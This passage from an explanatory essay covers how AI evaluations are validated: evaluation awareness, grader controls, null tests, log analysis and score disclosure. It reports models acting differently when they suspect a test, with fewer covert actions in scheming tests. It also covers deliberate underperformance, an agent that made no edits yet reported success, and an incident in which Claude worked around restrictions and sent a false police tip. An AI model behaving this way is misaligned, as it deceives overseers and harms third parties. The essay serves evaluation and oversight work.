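assuming a straight-line relationship and equal scatter throughout. With r = 0.9 and k = 0.2, it falls to 0.38. A buyer could then rely on the benchmark to prefer this year's models to those of two years ago, but would learn little from it about which of this year's leaders to choose. Epoch's October round, in which a lead on the index did not carry over to the work, fits this pattern, though one comparison is weak evidence for it.

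The relationship between a benchmark score and performance elsewhere can also weaken over time. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, much as a school may teach to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The score then rises faster than performance elsewhere. A forecast is safer when the test is the job itself, as in Epoch's chart-making task. When Fable 5.1 began to pass that test reliably, Epoch could hand over part of the job without a theory of what the score measured.

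### Models that can tell a test from real use

The discussion so far assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, and that only the work or the standard changes. That assumption is weaker if the model can recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the capability to distinguish an evaluation from *deployment* (real use).

Researchers can measure whether a model can tell when it is being tested by showing it a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test, but this misses any suspicion that the model does not write down. With access to the model's internal activity, they can train a *linear probe*, a simple formula for predicting from that activity whether the model is reading a test prompt or an ordinary one. *EvalDetectBench* uses direct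 questions, and its transcripts include evaluations from recent *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

*EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark that measured how well nine frontier models could tell tests from real conversations, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best results were an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to recognising about 75% of tests while mistaking about 25% of real conversations for tests. For 0.95, the figures are about 88% and 12%. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

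Studies with probes consistently find that models carry information about whether they are being tested or used for real. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple yes-or-no probe worked well, and warns that models may easily recognise current tests of deception as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the signal grew with model size along a regular curve across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on six newer open models all reached an AUROC above 0.7.

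A probe can detect information that the model does not use. Test prompts also differ from ordinary ones in ways that have little to do with testing, such as length or layout. *EvalDetectBench* had to correct for which model generated each transcript, because if one model wrote most of the tests and another wrote most of the real conversations, a reader could sort them by style alone. These studies are good evidence that models can often tell tests from real use, but weaker evidence of how often they do so unprompted.

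Recognising a test does not distort the result unless the model also acts on it. Write h for the share of tests that a model takes for tests and a for the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. Suppose it misbehaves at rate t when it believes it is in a test and at rate u when it believes the situation is real. Then

misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in tests = (h − a) · (u − t).

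The first factor, h − a, is Youden's J again, here measuring how well the model detects tests. If the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, u equals t and the difference is zero, even if it recognises every test. But if the model recognises 88% of tests (h), mistakes 12% of real use for tests (a), and misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes the situation is real and never otherwise, it will misbehave 0.12% of the time in tests and 0.88% of the time in use, about seven times as often.

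Some evidence suggests that the second factor isn't always zero. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites research on tests for scheming, in which a model might secretly act against its instructions. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, and interventions that removed such reasoning could increase covert actions. These interventions may also change other things about the model, so the lost suspicion may not explain the whole increase. Still, an increase is what one would expect if some of the good behaviour depended on the model suspecting a test.

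Whether a model recognises a test matters more when the test measures a tendency than when it measures an ability. A driving examiner can find out whether a candidate is able to park, but learns much less about whether the candidate will keep to the speed limit when alone. A model that recognises a coding test still has to write a repair that works. It could score below its real ability by holding back on purpose, but that is a concern mainly for tests of dangerous abilities. For a tendency, such as whether a model deceives its users, the evaluator wants to know what the model does when it doesn't think anyone is checking, and a model that recognises the test can answer honestly during it and still deceive users elsewhere.

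A model's awareness of being tested also weakens the upper bound that a perfect safety score puts on its failure rate. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model recognises 88% of the tests, it mistakes about 120 for real conversations. Only those 120 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the bound for that behaviour is 3/120, or 2.5%.

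## How to check an evaluation before relying on its score

Evaluators rarely know in advance what score a model should get, so they usually can't check a test the way they could check a new thermometer in boiling water. They test how well a model repairs bugs, for example, because nobody knows yet. If a promising model scores 20%, it may be weaker than they thought or the test may be broken, and they can't tell which from the score alone.

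### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress* in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example is the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events such as colliding stars. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, but other groups built their own detectors and found nothing. Physicists could not tell whether Weber's detector was good without knowing whether there were waves strong enough for it to detect, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins argued that experiments alone could not break the circle, and that physicists ended the dispute partly by judging each other's competence and reputation.

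Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists had good experimental reasons to reject Weber's claim. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars, and their method of analysis picked out the pulses better than his did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, so the critics also ran his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also found an error in one of his computer programs. And Weber had reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings were about four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones.

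Franklin argues that experimenters can check an apparatus without knowing the disputed answer. They can test it on cases they already understand, change the object and look for the expected effect, and compare the result with that of an independent method. Collins objected that using test pulses assumes the detector responds to pulses and gravitational waves in the same way. Franklin has the better case about Weber, but Collins's objection also applies to evaluations. An evaluator who tests a grader on made-up answers assumes that the grader will treat real models' answers the same way.

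### Submissions with a known verdict

The easiest check is to test the grader, without running the model being evaluated, on work that certainly deserves to pass, such as the reference solution, and work that certainly deserves to fail, such as an empty answer. Shahidi and colleagues did this with the judge model that compares agents' patches with those of Meta's developers. On 142 tasks, the judge always passed the developers' own patch and never passed a patch that only added a comment, a patch from another task, or padding of the right length. It passed patches with only the first half of the changed files 8% to 28% of the time. These half-patches are the most useful controls because a real agent is much more likely to leave a job half done than to submit padding.

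To get a perfect record on the developers' patches, the judge only had to recognise that two identical patches match. In all five verdicts that Meta's engineers considered wrong, the judge had rejected a sound repair that was written differently, which this control did not test. SWE-bench has a similar control, a test for each task that only the repaired code passes, but OpenAI still found 82 faulty tasks in the Verified subset. A better set of controls would include a second valid solution and a plausible wrong one for each task.

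On some tasks, an empty answer should pass a check of the database. If a customer demands a refund that company policy forbids, the database should stay unchanged, so a grader that checks only the database will pass an agent that never replied. Submitting an empty answer as a control exposes this problem, and the evaluator can then require a reply as well.

Shahidi and colleagues also tested whether their automatic checks on the order of the models and the range of pass rates would catch a bad grader. They broke the grader in five ways and re-scored the same patches.

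| Grader | Pass rates of the four models | Pairs of models in the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Working grader | 64% to 73% | 5 of 5 |
| Compares each patch with the wrong reference | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Reads only the agent's account of its work | 90% to 96% | 5 of 5 |
| Sees the task but no reference patch | 90% to 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Scores patches by length | 54% to 65% | 3 of 5 |
| Passes anything that scores 10 out of 100 | 98% to 100% | 5 of 5 |

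The checks rejected all five broken graders. They would also have rejected the working one, because two of the gaps between models were smaller than the required 5 points. The team therefore used a looser rule, which it had set before re-scoring.

A believable ranking of models is weak evidence that a grader works. The grader that never saw any code still ranked the models correctly, perhaps because better models also write better accounts of their work. It failed the checks only because its pass rates were too high, and it would have passed them with a pass mark of 94.

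### The same model twice, and a model with a known change

Laboratories check a scale by weighing the same object twice, weighing a known standard and stating the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrowed this routine to measure whether further training changes a model's tendencies, such as whether it takes opportunities to expand its own resources. The test of this "self-interest" has 30 questions, each worded six ways, and a judge model labels every reply as aligned or not.

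In the *null test*, each model answers every item twice, so the true difference between the two runs is zero. Kaplan did this with 40 combinations of model and settings. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance.

The evaluator also has to show that the measurement responds to a real change in the model, because a measurement that never changes would pass a null test too. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table compares each copy with one trained only on correct answers. The last column shows the shift in a measure of internal activity that researchers associate with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift in the copy trained only on harmful answers.

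| Harmful share of the training | Change in aligned replies, reasoning on | Change in aligned replies, reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the test detected no change until 90% of the training material was harmful. This is Collins's circle again, because Kaplan knew how much of the material was harmful but not how much it had changed the model. Either the training had little effect or the test was missing it. Testing with reasoning off and reading the model's internal activity both suggested a steady change. The test correctly showed that the model's answers with reasoning on had barely changed, but anyone who concluded from this that the training had done no harm would have been wrong.

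A second method is useful only if it can fail in different ways from the first. Kaplan had another judge model rate the replies from 1 to 7, and it also found no change at 75% with reasoning on. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the training did, because both judges read the same replies. The internal reading was more independent, but by itself it would have raised a false alarm. Training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did, although the model behaved no worse on self-interest.

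Another check is to run the evaluation on a model that others have already tested and compare the scores. When Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard, the mismatch pointed to the memory limits in Anthropic's setup. Matching scores are weaker evidence that an evaluation is sound, since two evaluators who use the same faulty tasks will get the same wrong score.

When a comparison finds no difference, the evaluator should report how large a difference it could have missed. Kaplan gives the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

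smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result was about 3 points for self-interest with reasoning on, and 11 to 23 points for compliance with harmful requests, which had only 35 questions. Shahidi and colleagues had the same problem when they told an agent to narrate its work in Early Modern English, which ought to be harmless. Its pass rate fell from 76% to 66% on 38 tasks. The drop was not significant, but the interval ran from 0 to 24 points, so the test could not show that the instruction was harmless either. A sabotaged agent, which made no edits and reported success, scored 0%.

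A null test compares a model with itself, so it covers only what varies between the two runs. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest change the test could detect. Some of his comparisons with reasoning on used different servers. He also argues that a judge's biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change. That holds if the biases are the same for both versions, but a null test can't show whether they are. Fiedler's judges would have passed a null test on each model and still ranked the two models in the wrong order.

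An average can also hide a large change in one tendency. In Kaplan's preliminary run, fully harmful training lowered the overall score across seven tendencies by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

### What the log adds to the verdict

Controls test an evaluation in general, but finding out what happened in a particular run requires reading its *log*, the full record of what the model received, did and submitted, and how the grader judged it. *Log analysis* is the systematic study of these records. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes using logs to answer the main question, such as whether an agent can solve a coding challenge, from using them to check that the evaluation worked as intended.

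Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, checked the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that better agents failed relatively more often. Two judge models then read the instructions, the log and the official answer, without seeing the verdict, and decided whether the attempt should have passed. People checked every task that the judges flagged. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

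Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original score corresponds to 10.4 of 50 tasks and the new one to 10 of 25, so the agents had passed almost none of the excluded tasks. Removing any 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would have roughly doubled the score, so the increase alone is not evidence for Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmark had underestimated the agents' capability by about half. The evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from the reading, and the search started from suspicious failures, so it would have missed most false passes.

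Evaluators can also use logs to distinguish failures that count the same in the score. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline would care about that difference, though 13 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

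Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the analyst first decide which inference to test, then confirm that the logs contain everything needed to test it, check the labels against human judgement on fresh cases, and compare how often a behaviour such as attempted cheating occurs in passes and in failures. The last step shows whether that behaviour could have raised the score.

One objection to log analysis is that a judge model reads the logs, and someone then has to evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished record is much easier than carrying out the task. This is plausible for an agent that opens a file of answers, but less so for subtle cheating by a model more capable than the judge. In practice, the human check on fresh cases ends this chain of evaluations, but it works only for behaviour that people can recognise.

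### A police tip that no score recorded

Some events in an evaluation log don't affect the score. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

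Neither a pass or fail for the task nor a control test of the grader would have revealed the tip. A log can, but only if someone reads it. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents further incidents of this kind but makes the tests less like real use, where agents have internet access.

The same month, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance on such incidents. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that break the operator's limits. The agencies recommend monitoring for unexpected activity and validating the monitors themselves. An evaluator could plant a harmless violation in a practice run and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm.

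### Rerun, regrade or reuse

After the people who maintain a benchmark fix the faults that checks reveal, they have to decide what to do with the old scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted a rule for this with version 4.0. Each version number has three parts, and the part that changes determines what evaluators have to repeat.

| Number that rises | What changed | Old results |
|---|---|---|
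| First | Anything the agent encounters, such as tasks, instructions, tools or memory | Run the agents again |
| Second | The grader, such as a test that was too strict | Grade the old attempts again |
| Third | Documentation and other changes that should not affect results | Keep the scores |

The update fixed 19 tasks, adjusted time and memory limits, and removed eight tasks, two of them because every current model solved them in all five attempts. Removing easy tasks lowers scores even if no model has changed. A model that passes 50 of 100 tasks scores 50%, but if the maintainers remove ten that it passes, it scores 40 out of 90, or 44%. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are therefore not comparable, which is why the first number in the version had to rise.

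*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, also recommends numbered versions but assigns bug fixes to the last number. Terminal-Bench's rule is more useful because fixing a bug in a grader can change a score by several points.

Terminal-Bench's rule for what to repeat after an evaluation changes has two weaknesses. When a loophole in the grader is closed, the rule calls for regrading earlier runs. An agent that used the loophole will then fail, although it might have done the task properly if the loophole had been closed when it ran. The rule also requires no repetition when a software package is pinned to one version, but that is safe only if the earlier agents ran with the same version.

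Regrading also requires saved copies of the old attempts. Meta had not stored the agents' patches while building its benchmarks, so Shahidi and colleagues had to rerun the models before they could test the broken graders.

### What the checks cost

Grading known submissions takes little work. Meta's five kinds of patch on 142 tasks require about 700 verdicts and no agent runs, whereas one round of testing four models took about 480 agent runs, and one benchmark needed five rounds. A null test roughly doubles the work of testing a model, though the second run also makes the score more precise. Kaplan would need four times as many questions to halve the smallest detectable change.

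Having a model read the logs usually costs much less than producing them. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the agent rereads everything at every step. It processes about 5 million tokens in total, but the finished log has only 100,000, so one reading takes about a fiftieth of the work. (Caching makes the agent's rereading cheaper and narrows the gap.)

People can read far fewer logs than an automatic monitor can, but a small random sample is enough to find common problems. By the rule of three, a sample of 60 logs is very likely to include a fault that affects 5% of runs. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 logs to find, so finding rare events such as the police tip requires automatic monitoring.

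The International Network recommends small trial runs before a full one but does not say which checks an evaluator with little money should do first. Scoring known submissions and reading a few dozen logs is a sensible start, because both are cheap and catch faults that would make every later run worthless. Repeated runs and tests with known changes are worth paying for when a decision depends on a small difference or on finding no difference.

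### What a published score should disclose

NIST's draft guidelines, AI 800-2, have a section on analysing and reporting results. As Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it, the draft asks evaluators to consider publishing the result for each task as well as the total, to limit their claims to what the evidence supports, and, as an emerging practice, to release transcripts. The researchers at Princeton would add the variation between runs on each task. Together with the International Network's guide and ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, this suggests that a published score should come with:

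- the purpose of the evaluation, the uses it is meant to inform and any ties between the evaluator and the developer;
- the versions of the model, benchmark and code, the company that served the model, and the prompts, tools, reasoning setting and limits;
- the grader, including a judge model's version and instructions, and how well it agreed with people;
- the rule for counting passes, the number of attempts, and the treatment of crashes, refusals and cheating;
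- the result of every attempt, with a margin of error for the total;
- the settings that the evaluator tried and discarded, and whether the final tasks were separate from those used for tuning;
- the results of the control tests, and the logs or an account of who reviewed them and how.

A reader who has the results for each task can make a paired comparison or drop a task that later proves faulty. Outsiders can also use logs to find problems that the evaluator missed. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, where people used the public logs to work out how far a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard.

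Full disclosure is risky because published tasks can end up in the next model's training data, and some tasks and logs contain details of weapons or cyberattacks. ISED recommends keeping part of every test set private and suggests that impartial outside bodies hold the private tasks. In its view, a large share has to stay private to reduce contamination substantially. Readers then can't inspect those tasks, but the evaluator can still publish how often the reference solutions, empty answers and half-finished answers passed.
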